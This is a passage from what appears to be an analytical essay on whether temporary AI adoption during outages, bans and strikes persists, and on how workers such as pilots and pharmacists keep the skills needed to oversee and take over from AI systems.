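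Working from home comes closer to true hysteresis. By mid-2023, offices had reopened and the infection risk had fallen, yet people still worked at home four times as much as in 2019. In *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), Barrero, Bloom and Davis gave several reasons to expect this, most of which correspond to mechanisms discussed above. Working from home had gone better than most people expected, which corrected their beliefs. The average worker had put 15 hours and $561 into setting it up, a sunk cost. The stigma had also faded because so many people had done it at once.

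People who try a new arrangement do not always want to keep it. *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015) describes an experiment that Bloom and three colleagues ran at the Chinese travel agency Ctrip. Call-centre staff who had volunteered to work from home were randomly assigned to work there or in the office for nine months. When the company then let them choose again, over half switched. Some had found working from home lonely. The company's gain from home working almost doubled after staff made this second choice, so the trial was useful partly because it led many to change their minds.

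How well the substitute did the job, once people could compare, seems to have mattered most across these cases. A therapist can do much the same work by video, but an orthopaedic surgeon needs to examine a knee in person. Far more home working remained in finance and software than in shops or factories. Automated moderation did its job badly, since about half of the people who complained were right.

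Whether a change lasted also depended on who gained from keeping it. Employees saved the commute and resisted losing that benefit. YouTube's users gained nothing from unreviewed removals, and its reviewers were waiting to resume work. By this reasoning, a hospital that lets AI write discharge letters during a winter crisis would probably continue afterward if the letters are decent, because doctors dislike writing them. If the same hospital let AI decide whom to admit, it would probably stop after the crisis, unless nobody could see the mistakes.

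### Strikes and staff shortages

It is hard to find well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a strike or short-term shortage led to the use of AI and then ended. Several cases meet all but one of these conditions.

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, set out in February 2025 to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also expanded automated agents on its phone line. But the agency intends the smaller workforce to be permanent, so the cut is not a temporary shock.

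During the American video-game performers' strike, which lasted from July 2024 to July 2025, the game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader character that answered players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. The actors' union filed a complaint alleging that the company had replaced union members' work without bargaining. The strike probably did not cause this use of AI, because Jones's family had agreed to the copy and no actor could have answered millions of players live.

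A human service may not return when the AI meant to replace it fails. In 2023, soon after its helpline staff voted to unionise, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close the helpline and direct people to a chatbot called Tessa, among other resources. Within days of the planned changeover, users reported that Tessa was giving them dieting advice. The charity took Tessa offline but still closed the helpline. A researcher who looked only at chatbot use would see a return to normal, although callers had lost the human service.

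A nurses' or teachers' strike could be a much better test. Some hospitals or schools would use AI to cover the strikers' work, others nearby would cancel that work, and both groups would get their staff back on a known date. The difference in AI use between the two groups a year later would show how much of the emergency use had lasted.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The ban was sudden, applied to a whole country and had a clear end, so it is one of the best natural experiments on the temporary loss of access to an AI service.

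The first estimate of the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban came within weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Even if half of the Italian developers had depended on it, that half would have had to stop work completely to produce so large a fall.

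Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their earlier result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced developers' overall output showed no systematic change, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to do some work on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were slow to notice.

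The two versions cover different people and count different things. Most GitHub users do nothing on most days, so the later version records only whether someone was active on a given day. It would miss a developer who wrote half as much code as usual. But a true 50 per cent fall would almost certainly have left some people with no activity to record, and the larger sample shows no sign of that.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for much longer, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity by how often people started projects, added code or proposed changes to a project. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy relative to the other two countries. Developers' use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 per cent.

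The 6.4 per cent fall in output is an average across all developers, so the fall was larger among those using ChatGPT. If a third of developers were using it and the rest were unaffected, the users' output fell by about 19 per cent.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference from Kreitmeir and Raschky's result to the length of the study. Programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks, so in the first four days many may have been finishing work they had already planned. A longer study is also more likely to pick up differences unrelated to the ban, such as public holidays or a large project with many Italian contributors. The choice of comparison countries and the way each study counts work could matter too.

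The studies' findings on beginners also conflict. In *Beyond Code*, less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without it. Both findings could be right if beginners briefly worked faster on familiar problems and then got stuck on harder ones, but four days of data cannot show whether that happened.

The ban also left Italians with some access to AI. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code, remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that more Italians started using virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues argue, based on their own checks, that such workarounds hardly affected their estimates. If many people got around the ban, losing ChatGPT completely would have had a larger effect than either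 study found.

None of these studies measured whether people used ChatGPT more or less once they had it back. *Beyond Code* comes closest because it also covers the period after the ban. It found that "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems, rose by 9.6 per cent when access returned. Developers may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, or may have had more time for colleagues. The figure covers only their activity on GitHub, so it does not show how much of their work they handed to AI.

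Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used a more suitable measure in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They ran financial analysts' work through software that detects AI-written text. Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, and they issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

This method could reveal hysteresis if it were applied to reports from the months after the ban. Suppose Italian and foreign analysts used AI equally often before the ban, but during it AI wrote part of 8 per cent of the Italians' reports and 20 per cent of the foreigners'. If the figures three months later were 23 and 26 per cent, a quarter of the 12-point gap would remain. The Italians would be using AI more than ever, but less than they would have without the ban.

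### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are shorter than the Italian ban but much more frequent, and nobody chooses when they happen. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight large ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Share trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. It fell more for companies that had just published news and for those owned largely by institutions that trade often.

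The outages lasted about two hours on average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Trading dropped only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the same university, puts it at roughly 6 per cent.

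*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), a later study of private investors, found a similar effect. It compared 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, private investors' trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower and they made 6.3 per cent fewer trades. The standard error implies that the true fall in volume could plausibly be between about 1 and 10 per cent. Some investors will have switched to another chatbot, so the estimate may understate how much they relied on AI in general.

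Researchers disagree about whether this reliance is good for markets. Cheng and colleagues conclude that investors who use ChatGPT make share prices more informative in the long run. A study by He found that prices swung less during outages and argues that ChatGPT leads private investors to overreact in the same direction. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took in new information more slowly during outages, but its model predicts that this benefit of AI shrinks if too many investors rely on it.

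All this evidence shows that people depend on AI now, but it doesn't show that a past temporary shock had a lasting effect. An investor who tried ChatGPT last week, liked it and used it for this morning's company results would trade less during an outage. So would an investor who came to rely on it through a free offer a year earlier, which means we can't distinguish the two from the fall in trading.

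Investors who paused during an outage may still have been able to work without AI, since waiting two hours for it to return is often sensible. Unusually high trading just after an outage would suggest that they had postponed their decisions. Customer support agents could not put off a waiting customer, and those who had been using AI still did better during outages than colleagues who had never had it.

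To find hysteresis, researchers would have to follow the same investors after ChatGPT came back. None of these studies could do that, because they used market-wide trading data. According to one of them, the data include neither individual accounts nor what people asked the chatbot.

### Several chatbots down at once

When one chatbot fails, many people can open another. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail together.

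The outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were short. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times from the companies' status pages. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time, and a second period of errors followed. Claude's problems, which also affected its coding tool, ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours after a failure at a computing centre in Memphis. The centre's owner, SpaceXAI, said the failure had also affected other companies that use the centre, but nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause.

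Google's Gemini remained an alternative for many. Users reported problems with it too, but Google never announced an outage, as Schoon (2026) noted in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*.

*ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users* (Miller, 2026) collected a few social media posts from people who took the panic as proof that they had stopped thinking for themselves. These posts are poor evidence of how most people coped, because those who calmly carried on working had little reason to post.

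The morning of the outage could still be informative, because companies have records of how much code, correspondence and analysis their staff produced during those hours and how much they used AI in the following weeks. If some people discovered during the outage that a task was easy to do without AI, they might have kept doing it that way, as a few London commuters kept the routes they found during the Underground strike. No study of this seems to have appeared yet.

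### Did people stay away after the 2021 Meta outage?

The outage with the best follow-up affected social media. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by the company now called Meta, were unavailable worldwide for about six hours. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) describes a study, conducted with Dominik Rehse, of 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain. All used Meta's services and had software on their devices that recorded which apps and websites they opened.

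During the six-hour outage, Americans spent more time on TikTok, Snapchat and Twitter, while Spaniards moved mainly to Twitter and the messaging app Telegram. People who already used a rival service accounted for almost all of this shift, and few others tried a new one.

To see whether the change lasted, the researchers divided people into thirds by how much of their device time they had spent on Meta's services. In the four weeks after the outage, Meta's share of the heaviest users' time fell by 2.6 percentage points in the United States and 2.9 in Spain, relative to the lightest users. The middle third showed no lasting change in the United States and a smaller one in Spain.

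Most of the heavy users' time therefore went back to Meta. The American heavy users had each spent more than 21.6 per cent of their device time on Meta, and the light users less than 4.6 per cent. If the outage removed all of this time, the heavy group lost at least 17 percentage points more than the light group. A lasting difference of 2.6 points is at most about 15 per cent of that gap, and the Spanish figures give a similar limit.

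However, the difference grew from about 1.4 points in the first week to 3.9 in the fourth, in both countries. This is odd, because one would expect the after-effect of a six-hour shock to be largest at the start. The difference could have grown because people who moved to TikTok or Snapchat gradually drew in their friends, as users of the Indian payment app did. But something unrelated to the outage could also have been pulling heavy users away.

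One possible explanation is chance variation in people's habits. Someone who counts as a heavy user because of an unusually busy September will probably use Meta less in October anyway, and the lightest users did use it more after the outage. Valet checked this by sorting people using data from the first two weeks of September and measuring the change from the following two weeks, and the main result held. Even so, the gap between heavy and light users in America had already shifted by more than a point from one week to another in the month before the outage.

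Another possible cause of the decline is bad publicity. The day after the outage, former Meta employee Frances Haugen testified to the US Senate about the company's internal practices. But the decline was about as large in Spain as in the United States, and people who read a lot of news did not cut back more than others. The testimony is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though Valet does not rule out that it contributed.

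Whether people stayed with the rivals they had tried depended on the service. American heavy users spent more time on TikTok and Snapchat, and the increase lasted. In Spain, Telegram had gained a lot during the outage, but messaging showed no detectable increase over the next four weeks. People can enjoy TikTok without having friends on it, but a messaging app is of little use unless their contacts are on it too, and those contacts presumably returned to WhatsApp once it worked again.

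An AI assistant is closer to TikTok in this respect, so an outage could lead some heavy ChatGPT users to switch permanently to a rival without delegating less. The Meta study does not show whether people would also keep doing more of the work themselves after an outage, because its users lost a pastime and a way to reach their friends, and they could not replace either by working unaided.

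## Keeping the skills that human oversight needs

An investor can usually wait two hours for ChatGPT to come back, but a hospital pharmacy can't wait that long for its AI system. Suppose the system prepares each prescription and a pharmacist approves it. She has to judge whether the dose suits the patient, notice one dangerous error among perhaps a thousand sound prescriptions, and prepare prescriptions herself when the system fails.

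She can learn some of this without preparing prescriptions. A short course could teach her which mistakes the AI tends to make, such as confusing drugs with similar names. But she needs a rough idea of the right dose to recognise a wrong one that looks plausible, and she probably maintains that knowledge by working out doses herself.

A pharmacist's ability to notice rare errors depends more on attention than on practice at preparing prescriptions. After 900 correct prescriptions in a row, anyone expects the next one to be correct, and practice at preparing them does little to change that. Her employer could train this ability separately by adding known errors to the queue and telling her afterwards which ones she missed.

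Taking over from the AI requires more practice at the task itself than other kinds of oversight do, because the person needs the whole skill at short notice, possibly in a case too unusual for the AI to handle.

### What airline pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of people supervising machines that do their former work. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

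Today's airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 hours' flying experience. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

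Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots had recently practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns of them.

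| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Worked out the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed off course or altitude, or neared a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many then failed to check the faulty instrument against the others or kept following it. Training that only teaches people to spot errors would not have addressed this weakness. The pilots may also have noticed more faults than they would on an ordinary flight, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

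The study can't show how much of the weakness came from automation. It had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the airspeed fault. Casner and colleagues suggest that actively following what the automation does may preserve the skill. If so, supervision could provide some practice. But the correlation doesn't establish that following the automation preserves skill, because people who are attentive in general might do better on both measures.

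### Advice on flying by hand

The main American guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), is not binding. It advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying, at times for an entire departure or arrival and potentially for a whole flight. It also recommends that the captain decide when manual flying is appropriate, considering weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

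EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator, is also not mandatory, but its advice is more cautious. It encourages manual flying practice in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but asks airlines to assess carefully when passenger flights are suitable. EASA notes that automation has contributed substantially to flight safety. It wants airlines to monitor whether manual flying makes flights less precise and to adjust their policies accordingly.

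Pilots seem to agree that practice matters. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation group for the Americas, summarises a survey of 5,650 respondents, who said that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice and should be able to fly by hand when the situation permits. Their opinion is informed, but the survey doesn't measure how much skill a given amount of practice preserves.

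Neither regulator sets a number of hours. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent hand-flying practice and performance, but they tested only 16 pilots and could easily have missed one.

European airlines offer a possible test because their automation policies vary widely. Some require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could compare pilots from both groups on the same unexpected simulator exercises, although airlines with different policies probably also differ in their routes, training and recruitment.

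### Why people and firms keep too little skill

Maintaining rarely used skills at a reasonable cost is an old problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, points to military tasks that a soldier may never perform for real but must be ready to do. An army plans for such tasks centrally, but a firm or worker deciding whether to use AI may ignore much of the value of staying in practice because that value goes to other people.

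Battu shows this by comparing how a user and society weigh the present benefit of AI against the future value of the skill lost. Society gives that future value more weight. For example, a practised pharmacist can train juniors and later help another hospital, but her present employer earns nothing from either. So whenever AI replaces practice, the user chooses more AI than is best for society.

In Battu's numerical illustration, society does best with AI use at about 47 per cent, whereas the user does best by using AI for everything. Battu chose the weights, 0.58 for society and 0.035 for the user, to illustrate the idea and did not take them from data. The result therefore shows the direction of the error, which is too much AI use, but not its size. Some loss of skill is still worth accepting in this example, since people at society's optimum have only about three quarters of the maximum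 skill, compared with 95 per cent if they never used AI.

People can also practise too little by their own standards. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who learns by working without AI. She chooses between a short project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger, later reward. Resisting an immediate reward takes self-control, and the disutility of that self-control rises with the square of the reward she gives up.

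Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of success alone and an 80 per cent chance with AI. Success is worth 1 in the short project and 1.5 in the long one, after allowing for the delay. If the self-control cost is 0.8 times the squared gap, the value of working alone is:

| | No AI available | AI available but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Short project | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Long project | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Without AI, she chooses the long project. When AI is available, she could earn an expected 0.8 immediately by using it for the short project. Working alone now means giving up that 0.8, which makes it less attractive, especially on the long project, which pays nothing at first. If she is patient enough, she still works alone to build her skill, but she switches to the short project and is worse off even though she never uses the AI. If she is less patient, she uses the AI and stops learning.

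Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI can increase learning in some cases. In their model, a skilled researcher gives up more immediate reward when she chooses a long project, so some people prefer to stay unskilled to avoid the temptation of that reward. AI can make staying unskilled less attractive. The model covers only AI that does the whole task, not tools that explain or give hints. It suggests that people may practise more willingly when the AI is switched off than when they are only told not to use it.

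Workers and employers can also disagree about how much to check AI's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) considers a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how much effort to spend on checking. Failure usually harms her employer more than her, but she bears most of the effort of checking.

In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. She gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Her employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears 30 per cent of the cost of her effort. If doing the task herself costs her 2 points of effort, the average results are:

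| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches 59% of errors | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at checking the AI's work will delegate and check, which benefits both her and her employer. One who finds checking very hard will delegate without checking, which leaves her employer 2 points worse off than before AI.

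Improving the AI can make this worse. Suppose another poor checker needs only 1.2 points of effort to do the task. She does it herself because that gives her 3.3 points, while delegating gives her 3.1. If the AI's success rate rises to 67 per cent, delegating gives her almost 3.4, so she switches, and her employer's result falls from 7.1 to 5.4.

Modest training in checking could also backfire. With the original AI, this worker would start delegating once she could catch about 25 per cent of its errors with tolerable effort. Her employer would then get 6.4, which is less than when she did the work herself. An employer should therefore test whether the training makes people good enough at checking to replace doing the work themselves.

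Huang and colleagues also applied the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent when working with AI and 37 per cent for the AI alone. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and, by the model's estimate, caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors. The clinician's results with and without AI differed by two cases, which could easily be chance, but employers should look for this kind of gap.

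### When practice costs more than it saves

The strongest reason not to preserve a skill is that people may be worse at it than the AI. If they are, patients get poorer care when doctors handle cases unaided for practice, and customers face longer waits or more mistakes while staff prepare for a breakdown that may never come. Poor overseers can also do harm by overruling an AI that was right.

People have given up many skills without regretting it, and radio-beacon navigation may be another skill worth giving up. An employer needs a reason to preserve a particular skill, such as a realistic chance that the AI will fail or errors that only a practised person would catch.

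A rough rule is that practice is worthwhile if

chance of a breakdown × loss avoided in one + value of extra errors caught > cost of practice

In a made-up example, the pharmacists prepare 2,000 prescriptions a year without AI. The extra time costs $40,000. They also make six more harmful errors than they would have made with the AI, at an average cost of $5,000 each. A serious breakdown would cost the hospital $1.2 million if they were out of practice and $400,000 if they were not. With a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown each year, the expected yearly costs are:

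| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $0 | $40,000 |
| Extra errors during practice | $0 | $30,000 |
| Breakdowns | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $110,000 |

Practice is only just worthwhile here, and it would not be if the chance of a breakdown fell below about 9 per cent. At 2 per cent, practice would cost the hospital $54,000 a year more than it saved, and patients would suffer six extra errors a year in return for very little protection.

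The hospital can lower the cost to $40,000 by having the pharmacists practise on old prescriptions, where mistakes harm nobody. Practice is then worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is above 5 per cent. If practised pharmacists also caught a dozen more of the AI's harmful errors each year, that would save $60,000, enough to justify the practice even if the system never broke down.

The chance of a breakdown is hard to estimate for a new system. Even if it were 20 per cent a year, a hospital would have about an even chance of having none in the first three years. The loss may also be larger than it looks, because other hospitals that use the same supplier would be affected on the same day and could not lend staff.

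This calculation counts a patient's injury like any other loss. A hospital may reasonably refuse to expose a patient to a known extra risk for the sake of future patients, or may ask for consent first. This is another reason to practise on past or simulated cases when they are realistic enough.

### Remedies and the mechanisms they address

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason people keep delegating. If the reason is inattention, an end date on emergency AI use helps, because the old arrangement returns unless someone acts. An end date is easy to set, but managers can easily extend it, as Congress repeatedly did with emergency payments for telehealth. It can also do harm if the old arrangement no longer exists, for example if a hospital has dismissed its pharmacists by the time its AI licence lapses.

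Requiring an active decision to continue is safer because a useful system doesn't disappear by accident. The Bing experiment supports this, since many who stayed with Bing had forgotten or not bothered to switch back. Making the choice takes a few minutes, though a proper review takes longer.

When people lose skill at a task, the AI looks better by comparison, and actively deciding whether to keep delegating does not correct for this. For an important task, a few people should therefore get time to retrain before the manager compares their work with the AI's.

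Scheduled work without AI addresses skill loss directly. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, the amount needed depends on how fast people forget. At the paper's default forgetting rate, someone who does a fifth of her tasks herself keeps only 11 per cent of full skill in the long run. If the rate were twenty times lower, she would keep 71 per cent. A weekly day without AI could be far too little for some tasks and enough for others.

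The aviation evidence suggests focusing practice on diagnosis and judgement, which pilots lost more readily than their ability to handle the controls. Office staff, for example, could work out without AI why two sets of accounts disagree, but still use it to format the report. Fudenberg and Levine's model suggests blocking access to AI during practice, so that staff don't have to keep resisting the temptation to use it.

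Staff could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This gives them practice and prevents them from simply agreeing with the AI. The mathematics experiment described earlier offers some indirect support, because pupils lost less when the AI gave hints than when it supplied answers. But if staff record their own judgement in every case, the employer gives up most of the time savings expected from AI.

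Having staff decide a randomly chosen tenth of cases before they see the AI's answer would cost much less than doing this for every case. It would also show the employer how well staff perform unaided and whether they are getting worse. Customers would face little extra risk, because staff would still see the AI's answer before acting. However, this practice is less demanding than actually taking over from the AI, because staff know that help is coming.

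Keeping some experienced staff can make it cheaper to return to human work. In the earlier staff-shortage example, returning would cost the firm $600,000. Suppose keeping two experienced people would halve that cost, but would be $30,000 a year more expensive than using AI for their share of the work. Keeping them would be worthwhile only if the chance of having to return were above 10 per cent a year. They would have to keep doing the task themselves, because people who only supervise could lose the skill too. They would also need to train successors before they retired.

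Takeover drills prepare people for a sudden failure. They can use a simulator or old cases, so they mainly require staff time. But people who repeat familiar drills may learn only how to pass them. In the study by Casner and colleagues, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest when the instruments failed. The researchers suspected that such practice covered only a few well-known faults.

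The FAA similarly warns that repetitive exercises may not measure pilots' underlying skill and recommends including unexpected ones. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. The pharmacy could simulate a system failure on a date that only the manager knows, with a plausible wrong dose among the prescriptions. Staff would have to work out what had gone wrong as well as carry on without the AI.

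*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* also analyses three ways to change how people respond to AI. One is to make them cut back on delegation faster when they see the AI do worse than they do. In the earlier example of an analyst under a mandate, doubling this response would make the longest mandate she could recover from about two thirds longer. It would not help people who are already worse than the AI, because they would see no reason to cut back.

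A second option is to make delegation less appealing, for example by adding an extra step or rewarding practice. In the model, this has the same effect on people's choices as making the AI look less capable. With a penalty of 0.1 on delegating, they would treat an AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were about 0.63. This would work on people at any skill level, but it would also discourage delegation where the AI is the better choice.

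The third option is to penalise AI-generated work when someone detects it. This might suit homework that pupils are supposed to do themselves. In a workplace it would probably encourage people to hide their AI use, which would make oversight harder. Employers using a faulty detector would also penalise some people who had done the work unaided. The paper tests all three ideas only in its model, so it doesn't show how large their effects would be in practice.

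To address the gap between worker and employer, Huang and colleagues consider paying people to check the AI's work in ways the employer can observe. In their model, more people then check, and careless delegation does less harm. If the employer rewards time spent checking, staff may keep a document open to look busy, much like the padded queries at the Chinese medical-device company. Paying people to catch planted errors would be harder to game.

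### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of people's tendency to rely on such systems too readily.

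As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 14 is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

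Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design a system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

Neither article explicitly requires overseers to practise without AI or take regular tests of their unaided skill. A hospital could argue that the course its pharmacists took when the system arrived was enough. A regulator could reply that the pharmacists must have the necessary competence for as long as they oversee the system, so the hospital is in breach if they lose it. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but it would be hard to enforce unless someone measured the pharmacists' skill.

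Aviation rules are more specific. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot may fly by instruments only after some practice in the previous six months. The two articles set no such requirement for a pharmacist who approves an AI's prescriptions every day but hasn't worked out a dose herself for years.
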